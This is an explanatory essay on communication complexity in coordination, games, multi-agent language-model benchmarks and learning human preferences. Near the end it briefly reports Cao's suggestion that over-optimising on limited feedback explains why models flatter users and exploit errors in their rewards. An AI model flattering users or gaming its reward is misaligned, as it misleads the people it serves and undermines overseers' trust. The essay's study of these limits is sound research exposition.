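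The increase is smaller for problems whose answer stays the same when Alice and Bob reorder their strings in the same way, such as counting the positions that differ. *Communication Complexity of Permutation-Invariant Functions* (2015) proves that for these problems the communication needed grows at most polynomially, plus a term proportional to log log n, where n is the length of the strings. For strings of a million bits, log₂ log₂ n is only about 4.

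### When they disagree about what is being asked

Alice and Bob may also have slightly different ideas of the task. *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty* (2015) models this. Bob wants to compute a function g of Alice's information and his own, but Alice has only an estimate, f, which differs from g in a small fraction δ of cases.

Suppose Bob screens Alice's phone calls. She knows which of eight kinds of day she is having, he knows who is calling, and he has to decide whether to put the call through. If they agreed exactly on which callers to put through on each kind of day, she could tell him which kind it is in three bits. But if "day 5" means something slightly different to each of them, he may make the wrong decision.

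Alice can use examples instead. She and Bob look at the same random sample of possible callers, and she says which calls she would take. Bob compares her answers with what he would expect on each of the eight kinds of day, picks the closest match, and uses it to decide about the real caller. He still identifies the right kind of day, or an almost equivalent one, as long as he and Alice disagree about only a few callers.

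A protocol in *The Power of Shared Randomness in Uncertain Communication* (2017) does this even when Alice's and Bob's random bits don't quite match. If k bits from Alice are enough to compute either function with an error rate of at most ε, the protocol uses a number of bits proportional to k/ρ², where ρ is the correlation between their random bits. Its error rate is at most ε + 2δ + θ, and the agents can reduce θ by sending more bits. If ε is 2%, δ is 3% and θ is 2%, Bob is wrong at most 10% of the time. If 5% of their random bits differ, ρ is 0.9, and dividing by ρ² increases the number of bits by about 23%.

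This guarantee requires Alice's information to be independent of Bob's. In the phone example, the kind of day she is having must not affect who calls. Otherwise, the callers in the sample may be unlike the ones who call that day, and the small fraction of cases where f and g differ may be the ones that arise.

When the agents' inputs aren't independent, a small misunderstanding can greatly increase the communication they need. *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty* describes a problem with n-bit inputs that takes one bit of communication when both agents know the function, but at least on the order of √n bits when Alice is unsure of it, even if she and Bob can exchange messages in both directions. For inputs of a million bits, √n is 1,000. Alice and Bob are both trying to get the right answer, so the extra communication comes entirely from their different ideas of the function. A person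 and an AI system working on the same problem will rarely have independent information, so they can't count on the better guarantee for independent inputs.

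## How much must agents communicate to act together?

Agents who share a goal and understand each other can still get in each other's way. Suppose a dispatcher gives Alice one of ten repair jobs at random each day, and Bob must pick a different one. Alice could name her job, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, but Bob can avoid her job without knowing which one it is.

Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009), in *Coordination Capacity*, worked out how much communication such patterns of action require. They fix a target pattern, which gives a probability to each pair of actions, and look for the lowest rate at which Alice can send bits so that the pair's actions match the pattern in the long run. That rate is the mutual information between the two actions, meaning the number of bits that seeing one action reveals about the other. With k jobs, someone who knows nothing about Alice's job thinks Bob equally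 likely to be doing any of the k, an uncertainty of log₂ k bits. Seeing Alice's job rules out one of them and leaves log₂(k − 1) bits. The rate is therefore

log₂ k − log₂(k − 1) = log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits per round.

If Bob must take a different job from Alice, the required communication rate is 1 bit for two jobs, since only one job is left for him. For ten jobs it is about 0.15 bits, and it keeps falling as jobs are added. If Bob had to take the same job as Alice, the rate for k jobs would be log₂ k bits, which rises with the number of jobs.

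Alice can average less than one bit per round by covering many rounds in one message. Suppose she knows her jobs for the next 100 days, and she and Bob have the same long list of random 100-day schedules for him. A random schedule avoids her job on all 100 days with probability (9/10)^100, or about one in 38,000. A list of 2^18 schedules has a 99.9% chance of containing one that fits, and she can send its number in 18 bits. Naming all her jobs would take 333 bits. No list can guarantee a fit with 15 bits, because each schedule fits about one in 38,000 of Alice's possible job sequences, so 2^15 (32,768) schedules can't cover them all. If Alice learns her job each morning, she has to send a whole bit a day to tell Bob whether she has taken his usual job.

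A third agent makes the problem harder. Suppose there are three jobs, and Alice, Bob and Carol must each do a different one. If Alice talks only to Bob and Bob talks to Carol, Alice must send 1.58 bits per round, enough to identify her job, and Bob must send 0.58. If Alice instead sends separate messages to both, Bob and Carol can each have a usual job and switch to the remaining one when Alice has theirs. This takes 0.92 bits per round to each of them. Cuff and colleagues reduced this to 0.89 with a method in which Alice first sends both of them a rough hint about her job, using only 0.04 bits each. Bob and Carol plan to do the two jobs other than the one in the hint, and if one of them clashes with Alice, that agent switches to the job in the hint. The total is 1.78 bits, but Cuff and colleagues could prove only that at least 1.58 are needed.

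### Patterns that an opponent can't predict

Suppose Alice and Bob are guarding ten gates against a thief, and must never be at the same gate. If the thief has a copy of their list of schedules, he may be able to predict where Bob will go next. The guards therefore need what Cuff and colleagues call strong coordination, in which no statistical test can reliably distinguish their whole series of actions from fresh random draws. A weaker standard, which the researchers call empirical coordination, only requires the right frequencies in the long run.

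If nobody assigns Alice a gate, she and Bob can achieve any pattern without sending a message, as long as they share enough random bits and agree beforehand how to turn them into a pair of gates. The minimum number of shared bits they need per round is called Wyner's common information. In this example, the shared bits select a random split of the gates into two groups of five, and each guard privately picks a gate from their own group. There are 90 ordered pairs of different gates before the split and 25 after it, so the split accounts for log₂(90/25), or about 1.85 bits. Describing one split takes about eight bits, but coding over many rounds brings the average down to 1.85.

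When someone assigns Alice her gate and the guards share no random bits, she must send Bob these 1.85 bits per round herself. If they share at least log₂ 9 (about 3.17) random bits per round, she needs to send only 0.15. *Distributed Channel Synthesis* (2012) treats these two rates, Wyner's common information and mutual information, as the extremes of a trade-off in which more shared randomness allows less communication.

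| Number of tasks | Bits per round to name Alice's task | Bits per round to avoid it, matching frequencies only | Bits per round for a truly random pattern, without shared randomness | Shared random bits per round that bring this down to the frequency-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 1.85 | 3.17 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.014 | 1.99 | 6.63 |

Even with a huge number of tasks, Alice never needs more than 2 bits per round. But agents can't always rely on shared randomness. *Coordination Through Shared Randomness* (2019) notes that a decentralised network may have no random source that every agent can see, and studies agents who each share random bits with only some of the others.

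### When messages can go missing

These rates assume that every message arrives. In 1975, E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber published a proof that if messages can be lost, some kinds of coordination are impossible however much agents communicate. Their example involved gangsters, but computer scientists now usually describe the problem using two generals.

Alice and Bob command armies on opposite sides of an enemy city. If only one army attacks, it will be destroyed. Alice may receive an order to attack, and she can tell Bob only by sending a messenger through enemy territory, where the messenger may be captured. The generals want a protocol under which they always make the same decision, stay put if there is no order, and attack if there is an order and every messenger gets through.

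Suppose they had such a protocol, and consider a case in which they both attack after some number of messengers have arrived. Suppose instead that the enemy had captured the last of those messengers and everyone sent after him. The general who sent him would notice no difference and would still attack. The other general would attack too, because they always make the same decision. So they would both attack with one fewer messenger arriving. Repeating this argument shows that they would both attack even if no messengers arrived. But Bob would then have heard nothing, just as when Alice has no order, so he would also attack when there is no order, which the protocol forbids.

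The test for common knowledge leads to the same conclusion. The sender of the last messenger can't tell whether the messenger arrived, so overlapping groups of indistinguishable cases connect every case to the one in which Alice has no order. The order's existence can therefore never become common knowledge, however long the messages are.

The proof does not apply if the generals accept a small risk of acting differently from each other. Alice can send 20 messengers and attack regardless of how many arrive, while Bob attacks if at least one reaches him. If each messenger has a 50% chance of capture, the chance that Bob misses the order is less than one in a million.

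### Too many confirmations

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that agents who reconsider after each message can fail to coordinate even when messages rarely go missing. In his electronic mail game, a city is either exposed, with a probability of, say, 40%, or defended, and only Alice learns which. Alice and Bob each score a point if they attack an exposed city together, or if they both hold back from a defended one. An agent who attacks alone loses two points, and every other outcome scores zero.

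If the city is exposed, Alice's computer e-mails Bob's. His computer automatically replies, hers automatically confirms the reply, and so on until an e-mail goes missing. If each e-mail has a 1% chance of going missing, the computers send 100 e-mails on average. Each agent sees only how many e-mails their own computer sent.

Rubinstein proved that the game has only one equilibrium in which Alice holds back from a defended city, and in that equilibrium neither agent ever attacks. (In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only their own strategy.) If Bob receives no e-mail, the city is almost certainly defended, so he holds back. Suppose Alice has sent one e-mail and received no reply. There was a 1% chance that her e-mail went missing and a 0.99% chance that it arrived but the reply went missing, so she puts the probability that Bob received nothing and is holding back at 50.3%. Attacking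 would lose her at least half a point on average, so she holds back too. The same reasoning leads Bob to hold back if he has sent one reply and received no confirmation, and so on for any number of e-mails.

After 100 e-mails, both agents know that the city is exposed, both know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels, yet neither attacks. With these scores, an agent should attack only if the other is at least 2/3 likely to attack, and whoever sent the last e-mail always thinks that e-mail was slightly more likely lost than delivered.

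Turning off the automatic replies solves the problem. Alice can then send a single e-mail and attack, knowing that Bob has a 99% chance of receiving it. If Bob receives it, he knows that she will attack, so they attack an exposed city together 99% of the time. They could get the same result with the replies on by agreeing to act on the first e-mail and ignore the rest, but whenever Alice received no reply, she would want to break the agreement.

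### Planning together

Communication can also save agents a lot of computation. Suppose Alice and Bob work on a ten-step task. At each step, each of them makes a private yes-or-no observation and then chooses between two actions. How well they do depends on everything that both of them saw and did.

If the agents can't talk, each needs a plan that says what to do after every possible sequence of its own observations. There are 2,046 such sequences, so each agent has 2^2,046 possible plans. Together they have 2^4,092 pairs of plans, a number with 1,232 digits. Better methods can skip most of these pairs, but the agents can't find the best action for one situation at a time, because Alice's best action depends on what Bob will do, and she doesn't know what he has observed.

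If communication carries no penalty, the agents can tell each other what they saw at every step, which takes 20 bits in all. They then always have the same information and can plan as a single agent. They might have to choose in about 290 billion situations, one for each combination of past observations and actions. Working backwards from the last step, they can find the best of four joint actions in each situation. This means evaluating about 1.2 trillion options, which a computer can do. When messages carry a penalty, the agents also have to plan when to talk, and they may lose part of the reduction in computation that comes from planning as a single agent.

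### Agents with different goals

Agents with different goals may not keep to a joint plan, because one of them may gain by departing from it. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player chooses independently and nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. If each player knows only their own payoffs, the players must exchange information about those payoffs to find an equilibrium, and several theorems bound how much. These theorems assume that players follow the protocol honestly, so they don't address the possibility that a player with a different goal may lie.

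A game between two players with N strategies each has N² possible outcomes. To find an equilibrium, one player can send their whole table of payoffs, rounded if necessary, and let the other do the calculation. This is close to the best they can do for pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) reports a result by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that finding a pure equilibrium takes on the order of N² bits.

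A version of the argument for equality explains why. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of the outcomes they like best. With a few extra strategies that give any dissatisfied player something better to switch to, the game has a pure equilibrium only if the lists overlap. There are 2^(N²) cases in which Alice's list contains exactly the outcomes missing from Bob's, so the lists don't overlap. As with matching strings, no two of these cases can produce the same messages, because swapping Bob's lists between them makes at least one pair overlap. Alice and Bob therefore need at least N² bits to be certain whether an equilibrium exists, which is a million bits if each has 1,000 strategies.

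If players may randomise, every game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium, but Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved that s players need on the order of 2^s bits to find an exact one. For 30 players, 2^s is about a billion. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* points out that their proof uses a game whose equilibrium probabilities have exponentially long descriptions. Players who accept an approximate equilibrium don't need to write those probabilities in full.

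*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016), by Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein, showed that even for approximate equilibria, with a small enough fixed tolerance, the number of bits grows exponentially with the number of players. This holds even if a small fraction of players may be dissatisfied with their strategies. For two players, the number of bits grows at least as fast as some power of N. That power may be very small. If it were 0.01, N^0.01 would be little more than 1 for a million strategies. Mika Göös and Aviad Rubinstein raised the two-player bound in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018). They also mention a protocol whose number of bits grows only as a power of log N, but it has a much looser tolerance, under which a player could still gain up to 0.382 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

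Reaching an equilibrium doesn't ensure a good outcome either. Hume's two farmers are in equilibrium when neither helps the other, and they can reach it without communicating.

Players can often communicate less by basing their choices on a shared signal. In a correlated equilibrium, a device picks a combination of actions and privately sends each player their part, and nobody can gain by disobeying. A traffic light does this for two drivers who reach a crossing at the same time. A weaker version, coarse correlated equilibrium, only requires that nobody would gain by committing to a fixed action before receiving their part.

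Players can find a coarse correlated equilibrium by playing the game repeatedly. After each round they announce their actions, and each player then gives more weight to actions that would have earned more so far. The record of their joint actions approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The device can then pick a past round at random and tell each player to repeat their action from it. With 30 players, two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, 1,000 rounds are enough by standard bounds for a tolerance of 0.1 with 99% probability. The players announce 30,000 bits in total, although each of their payoff tables has about a billion entries. This method doesn't produce a Nash equilibrium, because the actions in the record are usually correlated and a Nash equilibrium requires independent choices.

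The saving in communication depends on how much error the players tolerate. *Communication Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium in Two-Player Games* (2017) describes a game with N strategies per player and a single pure equilibrium that takes on the order of N bits of communication to find. Once the players have a precise enough correlated equilibrium, they can work out the pure one with little further communication, so finding that correlated equilibrium must take nearly as many bits.

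### Can language-model agents agree?

Developers increasingly build systems in which several language models work together by exchanging messages. In many experiments with such agents, researchers can easily see how little communication a good protocol would need. This helps them tell whether the agents fail because bandwidth is limited or because they use it poorly.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a random whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had to agree on one of these numbers and had no preference about which. In each round, every agent sent all the others a proposal and a short justification. The run ended when at least two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents could have solved the problem almost at once by each announcing their number, which takes 6 bits, and adopting the lowest.

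Without any saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. Groups usually failed by running out of time, rarely by settling on an invalid number. Just mentioning possible saboteurs in the instructions reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

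*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tested agents of this kind with a conventional algorithm that filters the proposals each agent receives, an established way to limit the influence of faulty or malicious participants. The algorithm restored agreement in groups where every agent could communicate with every other, and improved it in some sparser networks. The agents already had enough bandwidth to agree but lacked a reliable rule for using what they received.

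Stronger models reliably reach simple agreement. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents that could message only their neighbours. When the agents had to agree on either 0 or 1, five models succeeded at least 99% of the time. They did worse on a network version of the repair-job problem, in which neighbours had to choose different roles from a fixed set. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 62% of these cases. In a separate test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, success on all five benchmark tasks fell to nearly zero with 100 agents.

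In the transcripts, agents sometimes agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out in the remaining rounds. In other cases, each agent assumed a strategy at the start and never told its neighbours. A convention fixed in advance would have avoided both problems, as a shared list of schedules does for Alice and Bob.

### Pooling what each agent knows

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) studied groups whose members each know something the others don't. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. The facts they all know favour the wrong destination. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The right choice becomes clear only when the agents put such facts together.

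Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Part of this gap comes from task selection, because Li and colleagues kept most tasks only if GPT-4.1 usually succeeded with all the facts and usually failed with one agent's share. But this doesn't explain why discussion helped so little. Human groups had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

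Giving the agents more rounds to talk didn't solve the problem. On three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% with five rounds to 23.3% with 15, then fell to 13.3% with 20. Changing what the agents said made a much bigger difference, as these results for 18 tasks show.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Free discussion, with another agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
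| Two rounds of sharing one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Everyone revealing all their facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents failed because they agreed with one another before anyone had mentioned the facts that mattered. They had enough bandwidth, since the facts fit easily into one round of messages, and they could reason well enough once they had the facts.

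In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) concluded instead that agents often gather enough information but can't combine it. They divided the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents, and graded the problems by how much communication they require. The best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9%. The main evidence for their conclusion is that on the easiest problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% for partial correctness but only 62% for exact answers. However, the partial score on these problems counts answers that are close to the right one. An agent could come close without some of the data, so the gap doesn't prove that the agent had received everything it needed.

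Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separated these possibilities by checking which facts reached the final agent and comparing its answer with the best possible prediction. In one task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered, another knew the product's specifications, and they had to decide whether the two were compatible. When the agents exchanged only their probabilities of a match, even the best way of combining them gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases, compared with all 60 when they exchanged the specifications. The probabilities were accurate, so the loss came from the choice of message, as it did with the coin tosses. Agents would run the same risk if they saved bandwidth by exchanging only the actions they propose, an idea discussed in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026).

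Another of Chu and Shen's tasks tested whether agents benefit from asking a question first. One agent had a table of yes-or-no entries, and another knew which entry they needed. If the agent with the table must send a single message without knowing the question, the number of bits it needs is proportional to the size of the table. If the other agent asks first, a table of 64 entries takes 6 bits for the question and 1 for the answer. Two Qwen3.5 models did the task with messages limited to 64 tokens, the chunks of text that language models process. They answered all 100 questions correctly when they could ask first, and 74 correctly when the agent with the table had to send its entries without knowing the question.

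Bandwidth was an obstacle here only because the agents sent each entry with its own label. In a compact code, the whole table of 64 entries fit within the limit, and the larger Qwen3.5 model answered every question correctly without asking first. The Gemma model gained nothing from the chance to ask. In 32 of 50 conversations, the agent that knew which entry was needed did not name it in its message.

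Chu and Shen then gave the larger Qwen3.5 model a table of 1,024 entries and enough bandwidth to send all of it, but it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When they raised the final agent's reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens without changing its instructions, it answered all 25 correctly.

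## How many answers does it take to learn what people want?

An AI system must learn a person's goal before it can adopt it, and developers often have systems learn goals from people's comparisons of two outcomes. A reward function describes a goal by giving every outcome a score. By the counting argument, if K reward functions are plausible before the first question, identifying the right one takes at least log₂ K yes-or-no answers.

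Suppose Alice finds each of D outcomes either acceptable or unacceptable, and her view of one outcome reveals nothing about her view of any other. There are 2^D possible sets of views, so a system needs D answers to be certain of hers, or about a million for 2^20 outcomes. Letting the system be wrong about a tenth of the outcomes only reduces this to about 0.53D answers, or 557,000, because about 2^(0.47D) sets of views match any given guess on at least 90% of outcomes. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bases a lower bound on a similar case, in which each situation has its own unknown sign that determines which of two actions is better.

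Most preferences have more structure than this. If Alice is choosing between train journeys, her score for a journey might be a weighted sum of d features, such as price, length and number of changes. With 20 features and 1,024 possible values for each weight, there are 2^200 candidate reward functions. By the counting argument, the minimum is then only 200 answers, however many journeys are possible.

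*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) shows that a system can learn a full ranking from far fewer comparisons when preferences have structure. Standard sorting methods rank n unrelated items with about n log₂ n comparisons, which is 10,240 for 1,024 dishes. Suppose instead that each dish has a position on d scales, such as sweetness and spiciness, and that Alice prefers dishes closer to her ideal point. The number of possible rankings then grows only like n^(2d). With two scales and 1,024 dishes, that is about 2^40 rankings, so the counting minimum falls to roughly 40 answers. The paper's algorithm needs only slightly more than d log n comparisons on average, but it has to choose each question based on the earlier answers. If the system asks about random pairs instead, Alice must compare almost all of the 523,776 pairs.

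### Answers that are sometimes wrong

People don't always choose the outcome they value more. Researchers often describe their choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that Alice chooses outcome a over outcome b is

1/(1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b)))),

where u is her score for an outcome, between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably her choices follow her scores. If β is 5, she chooses an outcome that she scores 0.1 higher only 62% of the time. Her answer then carries at most 0.044 bits about which outcome she prefers, so the system needs at least 23 such answers for each bit.

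With noisy answers, the error falls gradually as the number of comparisons, n, rises. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an earlier lower bound for rewards with d features. In the worst case, with a fixed penalty on moving away from the starting model, the trained system falls short of the best one by at least a constant times d/n. For 1,000 features and a permitted shortfall of 0.01, the bound is 100,000 comparisons times an unknown constant. Protecting the privacy of the people who answer adds another term to the bound.

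The number of features matters less if most of them have no effect. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) shows that when only k of the d features matter, the lower bound on the squared error after n comparisons is proportional to (k/n) log(d/k) instead of d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k log(d/k) is about 46, so the minimum number of comparisons for a given error falls by a factor of about 20, ignoring constant factors. The system doesn't need to know beforehand which features matter, since identifying 10 out of 1,000 takes only 78 bits. The theorem requires a large enough number of comparisons, and k must be at most an eighth of the number of independent directions in which the compared outcomes differ.

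Finding the best k of n items takes more comparisons when the scores near the cutoff are close. In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016), a system that compares randomly chosen items needs on the order of n log n comparisons divided by the square of the gap between the kth and (k+1)th highest scores. For 100 items and a gap of 0.1, that is about 46,000 comparisons. A system that chooses its questions adaptively can stop asking about items whose places are already clear. In one case this reduces the total from about n³ to about n², or from a million to 10,000 for 100 items, apart from logarithmic factors.

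The number of answers needed also depends on their form. Suppose people see a fixed number of items at a time and report only their favourite. If an item almost never wins, the answers provide almost no evidence of where it ranks among the other losers. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that in the worst case, the number of answers needed to learn the ranking grows in proportion to 1/P, where P is the smallest chance any item has of winning. If the least popular item wins once in a thousand rounds, 1/P is 1,000. The bound applies when there are at least three items and every pair in the ranking counts equally, so it doesn't apply to a system that only needs the favourite.

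People also can't compare outcomes they never see. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes earlier proofs based on a model with two possible answers that almost never produces the better one. If the better answer appears once in a million attempts, the model has to produce about a million answers before anyone is likely to see it. As with the rare hazard in Nayebi's Proposition 5, these attempts are unnecessary if someone who knows the better answer writes it down.

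### When no amount of data is enough

All these bounds assume that different goals eventually produce different answers. *NL-PAC* (2026) gives a simple theorem for cases where they don't. Suppose a company tells a language model to label documents that contain private data, without saying whether work e-mail addresses count. The two readings of the instruction disagree on 10% of documents, and the model's labels are the same whichever reading the company meant. A system trained on those labels must disagree with at least one of the readings on at least 5% of documents, because its disagreements with the two add up to at least 10%. More labels can't reduce this error, but the company could resolve the ambiguity by answering one yes-or-no question.

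Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone leaves a much larger ambiguity. Even if a system has observed a person for so long that it can predict what they will do in every situation, it can't infer what they want without also knowing how they turn wants into actions, a process Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner.

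| What Alice might want | How she might choose |
|---|---|
| To eat cake | She does what she wants |
| To avoid cake | She always does the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine |
| To eat less sugar | She plans sensibly but gives in to temptation in the evening |

All four explanations fit. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Asking Alice what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are also behaviour. Someone who always acted against her own wishes would misreport them too.

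This ambiguity could lead a system to choose a very bad plan. For any reward function, consider its opposite, which turns every good outcome into an equally bad one. A plan that is close to the best under one function is close to the worst under the other. The amounts by which a plan falls short of the best possible result under each function add up to the full distance between the best and worst possible results, so at least one shortfall is half that distance or more.

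Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any complete explanation determines everything Alice does, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. The first three explanations in the table add almost nothing to that description. The program for the first, for example, can give a score of 1 to whatever Alice does in each situation and say that she chooses the highest score. The fourth must also specify how strong her temptation is, when it arises and what makes it worse. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make realistic explanations longer than degenerate ones like the first three, though they present this as a conjecture.

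Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing both Alice's reward function and the way her planner responds to it leaves her behaviour unchanged, and a program can make both reversals in a few instructions. Someone could design a programming language in which the right explanation happened to be very short, so the proof covers only languages in which basic operations, such as reversal, have short programs.

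Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning preferences. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. They must therefore share some assumptions that didn't come from observation alone, and a system could use such assumptions too. Even a weak assumption can be enough to decide between a goal and its opposite. If the system assumes that Alice's considered answers are right more often than not, it can reject the explanation that she always reports the reverse of what she wants.

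A more common assumption is that people make only random mistakes, as in the Bradley–Terry model. This fails when mistakes are systematic. If Alice puts off her tax return every day until she has to pay a fine, a system that models her mistakes as random will eventually infer that she likes paying fines. Researchers have had some success modeling particular biases, such as a preference for immediate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention a more flexible method, which starts by assuming random mistakes and then adjusts its model of the planner to fit a person's systematic ones.

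Another possible response is to study how people make decisions as well as what they decide. If Alice's decisions clearly depend on rewards, brain measurements could rule out a planner that ignores them. Someone would still have to decide which process in her brain represents what she wants rather than what tempts her.

The theorem therefore implies that every bound on the number of answers depends on a model of human error. The figure of 23 answers per bit, for example, assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that β is 5. The theorem doesn't limit how quickly a system can learn once it has a good model of human error.

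### Feedback as a limited or biased channel

Two papers from September 2025 claim to show more general limits on learning from human feedback. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats a person as a communication channel with limited capacity. The person's values shape their judgments, their judgments shape the feedback they give, and information can disappear at both steps. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, each of which calls for a different action, and a wrong action has a loss of 1. If the feedback carries at most C bits about the target, Cao uses Fano's inequality to prove that

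average loss ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

With 2^20 targets and 3 bits of feedback, the average loss is at least 0.8. The formula doesn't include the number of training labels, and Cao concludes that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound".

This is true only because every label in Cao's model concerns a new target, drawn independently of the others. The system must act on the 3 bits it receives about the current target, and labels about earlier targets don't help. It is like having to guess a new 20-bit password every day from a 3-bit hint.

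If the target stays the same, information from multiple labels can accumulate. Seven 3-bit labels can carry up to 21 bits, enough to identify one of 2^20 targets. With m such labels, Cao's argument gives a minimum loss of 1 − (3m + 1)/20.

| Labels about the same target | Minimum average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 7 or more | 0 |

Which case applies depends on what the system is trying to learn. A community's objection to fraud doesn't change with every label, so the system can learn it more precisely from more labels. A user's intention in a single short request may be new each time, and Cao's bound applies to that. Even then, the system can use what it has learned from other users to predict which intentions are likely. This reduces the effective number of targets, and the theorem treats that number as fixed.

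Cao pairs this minimum with an upper limit on the loss that depends on the same capacity. The upper limit contains a complexity term divided by the number of labels. But Cao's bound on that term grows in proportion to the number of labels, so the division cancels the growth. For feedback that carries 3 bits per label, the resulting limit is above 1, the largest possible loss. Cao also suggests that optimising too hard on limited feedback explains why models flatter users and exploit errors in their rewards. The theorems are compatible with that explanation but don't test it.

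Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers feedback that is biased in a fraction α of situations. There are two possible worlds, whose rewards differ only in those situations. In one world, labels there favour the better action with probability 1/2 + ε, and in the other with probability 1/2 − ε. Labels in all other situations are coin tosses. Let γ be the loss from following the best plan for the wrong world. Gaikwad's theorem is that after n labels, any learner can still expect to lose at least

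(γ/4) e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε atanh(2ε),

in one of the two worlds. With α at 1% and ε at 0.1, the minimum loss is 11% of γ after 1,000 labels and less than 0.01% of γ after 10,000. So although the paper's subtitle is *Why the Gap Always Wins*, the gap that it proves shrinks to zero as labels accumulate.

Gaikwad also describes an oracle that tells the learner which situations have biased feedback. With this oracle, about 23,000 queries are enough to reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ in the same example. The lower bound also covers learners that already know which situations are affected, so this doesn't prove that a learner needs the oracle.

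The formula also doesn't match the kind of bias that Gaikwad describes. In his example, two worlds have opposite rewards in the biased situations, so action A is better in the first world and action B is better in the second. In the first world, labels favour the better action, A, 60% of the time. In the second, they favour the better action, B, only 40% of the time, so they still favour A 60% of the time. Because the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, a learner can't tell the worlds apart however many labels it sees, even with an oracle that identifies the biased situations. Any learner must therefore lose at least γ/2 in one of the worlds.

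The formula is correct if labels favour A 60% of the time in the first world and B 60% of the time in the second. But then the labels favour the better action in both worlds, so they are noisy, not misleading. Misleading labels raise Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, because the learner has to know whether people are reporting what they want or the opposite. If someone knows which it is, they can tell the learner with a single bit.

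### Dividing things between people

When people have different preferences, a system has to combine them. Suppose Alice and Bob want to divide m items to maximize their combined value, and each item's value may depend on which others come with it. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved that finding the best division can require communicating a number of bits exponential in m.

In the hard case, Alice and Bob both value any bundle of more than half the items at 1 and any bundle of less than half at 0. A bundle of exactly half the items may be worth either 0 or 1, with no pattern. Suppose that whenever Alice values one half of the items at 1, Bob values the other half at 0, and whenever she values it at 0, he values the other half at 1. Every division of the items between them then has a total value of 1.

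Suppose two mirrored pairs with different values sent the same messages and so chose the same division. If they swapped Bobs, neither the messages nor the division would change. At least one of the new pairs could get 2 from some division, so the protocol would have to choose a division worth 2 to that pair. But that division would be worth 0 to the other new pair, who could get 1 by giving everything to Alice. Each set of values therefore needs its own messages, and Alice and Bob need at least one bit for every bundle of exactly half the items. That is 184,756 bits for 20 items and about 138 billion for 40.

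The argument covers any deterministic protocol that guarantees more than half of the best possible total. Guaranteeing half takes very little communication, because Alice and Bob can give everything to whoever values the full set more. Doing better also takes little communication when their valuations have a simple structure. For example, if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, Alice and Bob can each describe their values for 20 items in 200 bits, using 10 bits per item.

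### Bits per voter

When a large group chooses a single option for everyone, asking people for more bits doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice. Researchers measure the quality of a choice by its distortion, which is the average value people would get from the best option divided by the average value they get from the chosen one. A distortion of 1 means the group chose the best option, and a distortion of 5 means people get a fifth of the average value they could have had.

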